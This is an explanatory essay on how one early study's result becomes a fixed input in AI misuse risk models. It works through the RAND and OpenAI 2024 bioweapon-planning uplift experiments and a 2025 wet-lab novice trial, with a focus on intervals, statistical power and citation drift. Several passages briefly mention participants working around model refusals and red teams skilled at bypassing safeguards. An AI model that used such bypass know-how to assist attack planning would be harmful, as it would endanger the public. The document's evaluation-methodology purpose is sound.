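# How single early studies become fixed inputs in AI risk models and policy analysis

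## What an AI risk model needs, and how one study comes to fill the gap

A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm something is likely to cause over a set period, usually a year. Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators have long relied on such models. They are new in AI, but demand for them is growing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls on the companies that sign it to model the most serious risks of their systems. These models need numerical inputs, and AI research has so far produced few of them. A whole estimate may therefore depend on a number from one early experiment, and that number may stay in use long after the AI system in the experiment is no longer in use.

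Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation assesses how likely and how large that harm is. Touzet and colleagues also insist that an AI system's score on a test of dangerous skills is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. The model's output is an amount of harm and its likelihood.

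### The four factors

For harm that people do on purpose with the help of an AI system, a common form of the model has four factors:

**expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success**

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this form for cyber attacks and believe it also applies to other kinds of misuse. They start with a baseline, the level of each factor when attackers use little or no AI, and then estimate how much AI changes it. That change is the uplift, the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what the same people can do without it. "Expected" means an average over all the ways the year might go, so a model can give an expected harm of $40 million for a year in which the most likely outcome is much lower.

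The chance of success is usually the most complicated of the four, and modellers often split it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a fraud works only if the victim answers the message (40%), believes the story (25%) and makes a payment that the bank fails to stop (20%). The chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2%.

An input, or parameter, is a number that a model takes as given. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019), a glossary that grew out of a World Health Organization consultation, lists theory, published studies and calibration as the sources of inputs. Calibration means adjusting the inputs until the model's output matches observed data. It is of little help with AI misuse because hardly any data exist on harm traceable to AI, so modelers have to rely on published studies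 and judgment.

A careful modeller enters an input as a range of plausible values. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with values drawn at random from the resulting distributions, and report the spread of results.

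### An invented example

In a made-up country with invented numbers, 200 fraud groups each make 10 attempts a year. Of these attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 2,000 attempts, 40 successes and an expected harm of $40 million a year.

Now an AI writing assistant comes on the market, and a ministry wants to know how it will change the total. Researchers have run one randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. Of the 60 volunteers who had the assistant, 18 (30%) completed a simulated fraud, compared with 12 of the 60 (20%) who did not have it. Dividing 30% by 20% gives a risk ratio of 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. With so few volunteers, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.8.

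| Risk ratio | Chance of success | Successes per year | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 2% | 40 | $40 million |
| 0.8 (low end of the interval) | 1.6% | 32 | $32 million |
| 1.5 (central value) | 3% | 60 | $60 million |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 5.6% | 112 | $112 million |

The trial's results are compatible with anything from an $8 million fall in the cost of fraud to a $72 million rise. A minister who sees only the $60 million figure would conclude that the assistant raises that cost by 50%.

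All of this is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of an input, assuming the model's structure is right. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right factors and links them correctly. *The state of macro-energy systems research* illustrates the difference in another field, treating the price of a solar panel as a matter of parameters and the mathematical form of people's preferences as a matter of structure. Touzet and colleagues add that more data will usually reduce the error from a small sample but will not reduce the error from a wrong model.

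At least two of the fraud model's structural assumptions are doubtful. One is the table's assumption that AI multiplies the chance of success. The trial's result can equally be read as a gain of 10 percentage points. If AI also adds 10 points in the real world, the chance of success rises from 2% to 12% and the harm rises to $240 million, more than twice the top of the range. The trial can't show which reading is right for real fraudsters, because they start from a 2% chance of success rather than the volunteers' 20%.

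The other doubt concerns the three factors that the trial did not measure. Leaving them unchanged is less cautious than it looks, because it assumes a risk ratio of exactly 1 for each. If AI also increased the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success by 50% each, the total would be about $200 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models several cyber scenarios and finds that none of the four factors dominates; each contributes to the increase in at least one scenario. The study's experts also disagreed much more about actors, attempts and damage than about chances of success, so a trial that measures how often people succeed at a task covers the factor on which opinion is already closest.

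### Why one study is so attractive

It takes a lot of work for a modeller to get better evidence than a single trial. Historical data are scarce, and Touzet and colleagues regard tests under near-real conditions as intractable. The standard substitute is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from experts. But in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say this can take up to a month of part-time work by rare specialists for a single risk model. They were able to do it for only one of their nine cyber scenarios, with nine experts. For the others, they used language models in place of the experts and had a human reviewer check the results.

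They also considered building on uplift studies, experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI, but decided against it for the time being. They thought such studies were among the most comprehensive evidence available, but that each was expensive to run and applied to one AI model, and that the evidence "quickly becomes obsolete". They chose benchmarks instead, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run again on the next system.

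Not every analyst has a month or nine specialists, but any analyst can easily use a published trial with a ratio in its abstract. Doing so is reasonable, since a measurement under controlled conditions is better than a guess. However, *Development of a web-based tool for the assessment of health*, which describes an economic model for European health programmes, warns that inputs are especially imprecise when the only evidence is a small pilot study or some other early assessment. Young fields ordinarily have only this kind of evidence.

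### How a result becomes fixed

Suppose the ministry's analyst needs an uplift for fraud and finds the one trial. She copies the 1.5 into her spreadsheet but leaves out the interval, the year of the trial and the name of the assistant that the volunteers used. Her model appears in a government report. A year later a consultancy cites the report for the number, and a think tank then cites the consultancy. The think tank's readers would have to go back through three documents to learn that the figure comes from 120 volunteers and a product that no one sells any more.

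At that point 1.5 is a fixed input, meaning it is entered as one value with no range and no review date. Each step saves someone an afternoon of work, and nobody has been dishonest or even very careless.

Psychology gives some reason to expect the copying. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) report that even experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and overestimated how well the results would replicate. They also asked 95 students whether a large or a small hospital would record more days on which over 60% of newborns were boys. The small hospital would, because small samples stray further from the average, but 53 of the students expected no difference. People who reason this way will not notice when the interval is left out. Touzet and colleagues warn that users of risk models tend to give numbers undue weight, above all when they look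 precise.

The fullest evidence on the later steps, in which a figure is cited and re-cited, comes from far outside AI. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two figures through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents that others cite for these figures contain original data. About 80% of citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, end in a document that has no supporting data or does not contain the number. One text gave irrigation's share of world food as 40–45%, and a later document cited it for a flat 40%. At least one computer model of the land surface has used the water figure as a numeric input. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares from the available datasets,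 they got 18–50% for grain and 45–90% for water.

The irrigation case only partly matches the fraud story. The irrigation figures have no founding study, and the earliest sources with data that Puy and colleagues could find were cited only once each. The case is therefore good evidence that a number can become widely used without a study behind it, but weaker evidence that a single study's result comes to be treated as settled. Caveats were also lost less consistently than in the fraud story. About 9% of citation paths turned a hedged claim into a flat one, but about 8% turned a flat claim into a hedged one. If hedges are added nearly as often as they are dropped, careless copying may explain more of the changes than a steady drift towards certainty.

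Contrary findings may also be overlooked. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for a cancer operation, describes a network of 72 studies whose authors cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation works received two citations. A modeller who reads such a literature will find one number and no sign that anyone disputes it.

For AI, the sequence is a hypothesis. If it is right, later authors will repeat an early study's central value without its interval, its date or the system it tested, and will increasingly cite one another for that value. It fails wherever authors keep the caveats or treat the study as one piece of evidence among several. The cyber models are already some evidence against it, since they use ranges throughout and Murray and colleagues advise readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. The 2024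 experiments that compared plans for a biological attack made with and without a language model provide a more direct test, because many later analyses had little other evidence to use.

### Single values that are not fixed inputs

Many single numbers in risk work are harmless, and some of these are openly stated assumptions. In a 2025 analysis described by Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti asks how much the probability of an epidemic would rise if AI increased the share of science undergraduates capable of a certain laboratory task by 10 percentage points. He does not claim that AI does this, and readers can replace the 10 with another figure, such as 3. The result becomes misleading when someone quotes it without the assumption.

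A legal threshold is another kind of number. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. The agency chose this limit rather than measuring it, so new data on aircraft can show that a design misses the limit or that the limit is unwise, but not that it is false.

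Some model inputs are constants that many laboratories have measured with the same result, such as the half-life of a radioactive isotope in a model of a nuclear accident. Entering a single value for these is reasonable because the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect the model's result and the quantity will be the same in ten years. But an uplift ratio from one trial is uncertain enough to affect the result, and the ratio itself will change over that time.

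### Two senses of anchoring

Writers on this subject often call a number an "anchor" in two different senses. In the psychological sense, a person's estimate moves towards a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. People who saw the wheel stop at 65 estimated 45%, while those who saw it stop at 10 estimated 25%. Unlike the wheel, a published trial provides some information, so an expert who moves towards its result may be reasoning well. An observer can't easily tell how much of that movement is learning and how much is anchoring.

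Institutional anchoring occurs when an organisation keeps a number in its documents or databases after the knowledge behind it has changed, or without anyone checking it. The United Nations database that authors cite most often for the irrigation figures contains grain values that its compilers have not updated since 1995. This can happen without anyone's judgment being biased, because keeping last year's figure is less work and makes this year's report comparable with the last. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* discusses a famous possible example from climate policy, the estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Van der Sluijs and colleagues analysed this estimate in 1998 as an unusually stable object between science and government.

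Official reports and expert opinion can reinforce each other. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the emphasis on consensus in international climate reports had drawn attention to expected outcomes at the expense of more extreme possibilities, and that the numbers for those expected outcomes had then become anchored in policy-makers' minds. Expert opinion could also help keep an official figure in place, if experts who know the figure give estimates close to it and the next edition of the official document cites their opinion as a reason to leave it unchanged.

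## Tracing a number back to its study: the 2024 bioweapons-planning experiments

A reader who finds a number in a risk model or an official report can usually trace it to its origin. She starts with the exact sentence that contains the number, opens the source cited in its footnote, and looks for the number there. If that source cites another document for the figure, she opens that document, and continues until she reaches a study that reports its own measurements.

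Sometimes a number cannot be traced to a study because the cited document does not contain it, as happened on many of the citation paths for the irrigation figures. This is useful to know, because the modeller should then label the number as somebody's assumption.

When the trail does end in a measurement, six details belong beside the number:

- the system that the researchers tested, including its version;
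- the date of the data, which may be months earlier than the date of publication;
- the participants, and how many worked under each condition;
- the outcome, in the units in which the researchers measured it;
- the interval around the result, or enough data to work one out;
- the authors' own caveats.

The outcome measure needs the most care, because it can take only one citation for a written plan's score to be misreported as the probability of an attack.

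The two January 2024 experiments on planning a biological attack are good practice for tracing a number back to its study. Both compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. When OpenAI published the second, it knew of just one earlier result of this kind, from RAND, an American research organisation. The models date from 2023, so the scores are no guide to current systems.

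| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Two unnamed language models | GPT-4, version 0613; experts had a variant that did not refuse dangerous questions |
| Date of the data | Summer 2023 | No date in the report, which came out on 31 January 2024 |
| Participants | 45 people in 15 teams; the main comparison uses 12 teams | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, working alone |
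| Outcome | Viability of a written attack plan, from 1 to 9 | Chiefly the accuracy of written answers, from 1 to 10 |
| Interval | None, but readers can calculate one from the team scores | None in the text |
| Authors' main caveats | Small sample; planning only; no models without safeguards | Small sample; information only; no browsing or other tools for the model |

### RAND's red-team exercise

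*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reports a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an attacker. The researchers assigned three teams to each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. Nobody did laboratory work, and no randomised trial included it until 2025.

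Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans alone, discussed them at a two-day meeting and then scored them again. The main measure, viability, is the square root of a plan's biological score times its operational score (their geometric mean). A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, because good logistics can't make up for biology that doesn't work.

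| Access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | | |
| LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Both models together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.2 to +0.8 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and none of these is close. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report from the twelve team scores that Mouton and colleagues publish, using the version of the t-test that reproduces their p-values.

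The intervals are wide because there were few teams and they differed a lot. Plans by LLM A teams scored from 2.37 to 5.11. RAND also ran three extra teams on one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew a lot about getting around a model's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Judging by its chat logs, it seems to have owed this to diligent reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. Its score is less reliable than the others because only four experts assessed the plan and it did not go through the formal discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Still, RAND concludes that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether the team had access to a model.

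The result also reflects both the models' capabilities and their safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most teams using it fell back on ordinary web searches. A modeller therefore can't use this exercise to estimate the uplift from a model without safeguards.

Mouton and colleagues state their findings more confidently on the first page of their report than near the end, so a reader who copies from the first page will come away more certain than one who reads the whole report. On the first page, they put attack planning beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of the time. Near the end, they write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The second statement fits the data better. Every plan fell short of a satisfactory score, including those by teams without a model, so the exercise shows that the task was hard for everyone, but it can't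 show that the models were useless for it.

The report also shows why a source's arithmetic is worth redoing. It counts 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years and gives the share as 0.0001%. The correct share is about 0.017%. Anyone who used the printed percentage as a model's base rate would set that rate about 170 times too low.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with a narrower task. OpenAI randomly gave half of the biologists and half of the students access to both GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Each person answered five written research questions in a supervised session of up to five hours, with a median of about three. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, scored the answers without knowing who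 had used the model.

Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than biologists without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on how long people took or how hard they found the questions.

An analyst who copies only the figures 0.88 and 0.25 loses the context needed to compare them. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the ordinary version was given to the students, some of whom spent a good deal of time trying to get round its refusals. The gap between the figures therefore may not mean that AI helps experts more than novices. OpenAI also warns that the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, and it refrains from strong conclusions about how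 they compare with the experts.

People argued more about the significance test than about the scores. OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, task and group. With so many tests, a few are likely to look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, it ran 50 tests and the threshold fell to 0.001. None of the differences met the corrected threshold. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested that alone.

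Both choices can be defended. Without a correction, researchers who test many things will raise false alarms, and dropping it after seeing the data would amount to picking the test that gives the desired answer. But OpenAI built the experiment as a "tripwire" for dangerous capabilities, and it points out that for this purpose missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. A modeller doesn't have to settle the dispute. The correction changes whether the 0.88 counts as statistically significant, but it doesn't change the inputs to a model, which are the size of the difference and the uncertainty around it.

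The practical meaning of 0.88 points is less clear. The scoring was not additive, and a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in the same part of the answer. OpenAI therefore also counted the participants who reached 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. More participants reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either. OpenAI says it does not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

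### Too few people, or nothing to find?

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither study should count as conclusive, mainly because the samples were too small. Statistical significance depends largely on the number of data points, so the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants.

RAND concedes much of this. It estimates that its exercise could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample. Even that may be too low, since halving the difference usually quadruples the sample needed, which implies a figure nearer twenty times. If a model had improved the plans by half a point, the exercise would probably have missed it.

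But the objection fits OpenAI's study better than RAND's. OpenAI's participants scored higher with the model, and a larger experiment with the same differences would have confirmed an uplift. In RAND's exercise the average score fell, so a larger one with the same differences would have shown that the models made plans worse. Because RAND's sample was small, its result is compatible with a wide range of true effects, including a gain of 0.8 points and a loss of more than one.

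Walsh also objects to how both organisations worded their conclusions, an objection that larger samples would not answer. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it had measured the quality of written plans. OpenAI wrote of an uplift in "threat creation", but it had measured access to information.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, that popular fears about AI and biological risk "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". They point out that an earlier and more alarming study, in which students used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic, had no comparison group using only the internet. When researchers added one, they found no statistically significant uplift. They also stress that an attacker with the right information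 would still need materials, laboratory access and practical skill.

Taken literally, that sentence is compatible with Walsh's argument. Evidence can fail to support a fear because the danger is absent or because the experiments were too small to find it, and Peppin and colleagues themselves list small samples and thin reporting among the weaknesses of the research. They also make a stronger claim, that the evidence suggests access to current models "does not meaningfully increase" the risk. RAND's intervals are too wide to support that on their own, and OpenAI's scores lean slightly in the other direction. Their argument about the rest of the chain is stronger and doesn't depend on either experiment's statistics.

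The two studies are also less independent than they look. Peppin and colleagues note that Gryphon Scientific was involved in most of the studies they reviewed. Gryphon designed OpenAI's tasks and scoring, and two of RAND's eight judges were affiliated with the firm. If Gryphon was wrong about what makes a plan dangerous, both results could be wrong in the same way.

Even these careful readers changed some details. Walsh writes that RAND's most successful team was good at interpreting the academic literature about language models, but the report refers to literature in biology. He also writes that OpenAI used a single threat scenario, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that each of the five tasks concerned a different process and agent. Peppin and colleagues write in a table caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, although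 RAND's average went down. None of these slips ruins an argument, but they are the reason to open the original study even when a good summary is available.

### From a null result to a multiplier

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference that is no longer maintained, has a page on the attack chain that converts RAND's null result into a model input, an "uplift factor" of 1.01 to 1.04. The page is useful as a documented example of this conversion, which other analysts may do privately in a spreadsheet, but not as an authority on biological risk.

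In a chain model, an uplift factor multiplies a probability, as the risk ratio did in the fraud example. RAND didn't measure probabilities. Its judges scored plans, and no one knows what chance of success corresponds to a score of 3 or 4. The scores are compatible with both of the following rules, which are purely illustrative. If each extra point made an attack ten times as likely to succeed, LLM A's gain of 0.12 points would multiply the chance of success by about 1.3, and LLM B's loss of 0.56 points would cut it by almost three quarters. If every plan scoring below 7 were certain to fail, LLM A's move from 3.52 to 3.64 would change nothing.

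The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Dividing LLM A's average by the internet-only average gives 3.64 ÷ 3.52, or 1.03. If RAND had numbered the same viability scale from 0 to 8, both averages would be one point lower and the ratio would be 1.05 for the same plans. For the same reason, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

Even if the ratio is accepted as a measure of uplift, the wiki's range doesn't reflect the whole study. The range lies entirely above 1, so it includes the ratio for LLM A (1.03) but excludes the ratio for LLM B (0.84), whose teams did worse, and the ratio for the two models together (0.94). The range is also too narrow. As a proportion of the internet-only average, the interval for both models together runs from about 0.65 to 1.23, which is roughly 20 times as wide as the wiki's range.

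Staying above 1 might be defended by assuming that attackers will stop using a chatbot they find useless, so access to one never makes things worse. RAND's exercise gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Members of LLM B teams complained of inconsistent answers and of the time they spent checking them, and one said that the model may have slowed the team down. A modeller who still prefers a floor of 1 should record it as her own judgment and not attribute it to RAND.

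An analyst using this study accurately would enter the difference in viability points, with its interval, for two unnamed models from summer 2023. A formula that multiplies probabilities cannot use that difference directly. The analyst would also have to estimate how plan quality affects the chance that an attack succeeds. That estimate would be a second input with its own uncertainty, and RAND offers no evidence for it.

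### What official documents kept

Two major American reports cite one or both of the experiments, and neither makes the wiki's mistake. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), written for the US government, cites both experiments in a single citation but doesn't use their results. The report covers AI tools trained on biological data, and its introduction explains that general chatbots are outside its scope. It omits the experiments' samples, scores and models, which does no harm because it takes no result from them. Leaving out a study that doesn't match the question is good practice, though it may be hard for a modeller who has few other numbers to use.

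The other report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), had to deal with chatbots directly. It comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. The report considers whether the government should restrict models whose weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, are available for anyone to download. Its *Public Safety* chapter cites RAND's report in five footnotes.

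NTIA's chapter keeps mainly the caveats from the six details in the tracing record. It omits the number of teams, the scores, the intervals and the models' date, summer 2023. But it says that the added danger from open models "remains unclear", that earlier evaluations may not cover all available models, and that physically producing an agent takes expertise and equipment. Each statement cites RAND in a footnote and matches a limit that Mouton and colleagues acknowledge. NTIA deserves credit for including these doubts.

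Two other footnotes cite RAND for points its study supports less well. One follows a statement that modified models are hard to monitor, and the other follows a passage on how people might fine-tune open models (train them further on specialised data). RAND did not examine fine-tuned models, so its exercise did not measure either point.

The chapter's least qualified statement is that "no current models" offer uplift over what is already on the internet. Its footnote cites a Google DeepMind page about protein-structure software, introduced as a counterpoint, rather than RAND's study, so the statement cannot be traced further. It may be a fair summary of what NTIA had read, but it is stronger than RAND's result, and the chapter's notes do not cite OpenAI's study, which found higher scores with GPT-4.

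That sentence did not determine NTIA's policy. The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later, and it called for continued monitoring. Unlike the wiki, which treated the absence of a demonstrated uplift as a measurement close to 1, NTIA treated it as a gap in knowledge.

Peppin and colleagues quote the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. They present this as agreeing with the experimental evidence, but the passage they quote doesn't cite an experiment. RAND's report came out on 25 January and OpenAI's on the 31st, so the commission may have relied on RAND's report, on an early draft or on neither. If it relied on RAND, its conclusion adds no new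 evidence, so a modeller would have to check the commission's own paper before counting it as separate support.

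## Turning a small trial into a range instead of a fixed value

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) counted how many people completed practical laboratory work, whereas the planning experiments of 2024 scored written answers. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025 to complete five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials and represented the steps a laboratory takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

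A computer program randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the volunteers the laboratory techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which volunteers had used a model.

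For "system tested", one of the six details, the accurate entry for this trial is "the leading models of mid-2025" rather than any one product, because the available models changed during the trial. The volunteers gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

### Five ratios from one paper

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as the main outcome. Very few volunteers completed all three, so the researchers later fitted a statistical model that pools results from all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between volunteers. The paper therefore contains several risk ratios for the effect of AI.

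| What the ratio compares | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all volunteers | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Cell culture, volunteers who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |
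| Pooled model, all three core tasks | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Pooled model, a typical task of this kind | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A modeller in a hurry could enter "no effect", 0.79 or 1.42 and cite the same paper each time.

"No effect" comes from the significance test on the main outcome, which had a p-value of 0.759. This means the trial did not give strong evidence that AI helped people finish the core tasks. The test does not measure the size of the effect, so it cannot supply an input.

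The 0.79 is the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it. It is calculated directly from the counts, using an outcome that the researchers chose in advance. Its weakness is that it depends on the nine people who finished. If two more volunteers with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The 1.42 figure instead estimates how much AI would help new volunteers with a single new task of the same general kind. It uses far more of the data, and Hong and colleagues got similar pooled estimates when they changed the model's design. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the figure does not describe the whole sequence. A risk model that split an attack into three steps and multiplied the chance of each by 1.42 would multiply the overall chance by 2.9. The researchers' model gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together. One likely reason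 for the gap is that volunteers with AI did slightly worse at molecular cloning, with a ratio of 0.85.

Two of the intervals happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62, but one describes the three core tasks and the other describes a typical single task. Anyone who copies only the upper limit should note which interval it came from. Hong and colleagues write that their pooled estimate rules out effects above about 2.6, but that limit applies to an average task and depends on their statistical model and the AI systems of mid-2025.

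The right ratio depends on the factor in the formula. If the model uses a single probability of success for the whole sequence, the candidates are 0.79 and 1.32. The calculations below start from 0.79 because readers can check it by hand.

### Why "not significant" does not mean zero

A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect that difference.

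Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, a trial of this size had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the number of successes divided by the number of failures) and 73% power to detect a tripling. When success is this rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance of success. So if AI had nearly doubled novices' chance of finishing, a trial like this would have missed the effect more often than not. By the usual formula, 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would have required about 350 people per group.

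The researchers tested only whether AI helped, and the p-value of 0.76 is above 0.5 because the AI group did slightly worse. This p-value does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that give some people AI and others none, warns against reading a non-significant result as no effect without checking power and precision. Entering a ratio of 1 makes that mistake. It also replaces an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 with a value that has no uncertainty, although the trial would be compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it by more than 150%.

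This trial's null result is hard to reconcile with mid-2025 models making novices five or ten times as likely to complete the core tasks. A modeller who had feared an effect that large should lower her upper limit, but she has no reason to set her central value to exactly 1.

Other data from the trial suggest that AI helped with intermediate progress. Volunteers with AI completed cell culture about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of the stages the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. These stage results are not independent, because the same people are counted at every stage and must pass the earlier stages to reach the later ones. Still, they make a small benefit more plausible than it would seem from the 0.79 alone.

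### Why the first positive result tends to be too large

The opposite problem arises when a small trial does find a significant effect. Small trials give noisy estimates, so an estimate has to be large to be significant. If readers notice only the significant results, they will mostly see trials in which chance pushed the estimate upwards. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hong and colleagues' trial can show how much selecting for significant results inflates estimates. Suppose AI really multiplies novices' chance of success by 1.5, and many teams run trials as imprecise as this one. A trial would need a ratio of at least 2.7 to pass the same significance test. About one in six would reach that by luck, with a typical ratio of 3.8. The rest would show no significant difference, with a typical ratio of about 1.25.

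In this example, the null trials report ratios that are only a little too low, and their intervals usually contain the true value. The serious error comes later, when a reader records "not significant" as a ratio of 1. The positive trials, however, publish ratios that are far too high, so an analyst who copies one accurately, with its caveats, still gets an inflated input.

The exaggeration grows as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power. The statistically significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), which draws on more than 20,000 medical trials, found that power is often quite low even in medicine, an established field.

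### What happened to famous medical findings

Medicine has existed long enough for researchers to check how early findings fared. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, took 49 studies of treatments, each with more than 1,000 citations, and compared them with later studies that were at least comparable in size or better controlled. Of the 45 that had claimed a treatment worked:

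- later research contradicted 7;
- later research found a much smaller, shorter-lived or more limited benefit for another 7;
- later research confirmed 20;
- no comparable study had tested the other 11.

Of the 34 findings that had been properly tested, 14 (about 40%) turned out to be wrong or too strong. One trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody almost halved deaths from a form of blood poisoning. A later trial, more than ten times as large, found 11% more deaths with the antibody, though the difference was not statistically significant.

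The randomised trials that ran into trouble were smaller, with a median of 624 participants compared with 2,165 for the rest. That median is still about four times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial, though precision depends more on how many people reach the outcome than on how many take part.

Ioannidis also compared the famous studies with less-cited ones from the same journals and years. The famous studies were not clearly more likely to fail later, but they included fewer negative results. He suggests that leading journals may favour striking findings. If so, a modeller who uses a widely cited study is choosing from a set that contains too many large effects.

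First estimates of a benefit tend to shrink in later studies, especially when they come from small trials. That pattern is more useful than his 40% figure, which is not a discount rate for AI trials. He warns that the later studies were not necessarily right, since they sometimes involved different patients or conditions, and that chance alone could explain many of the differences in effect size.

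*Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) provides similar evidence from a field closer to AI misuse. It examined 431 statistical tests from 47 papers and found more extreme effects in smaller studies, which it attributes to small studies with unremarkable results going unpublished. That is probably part of the explanation, but researchers may also run small studies when they expect large effects, which would produce the same pattern.

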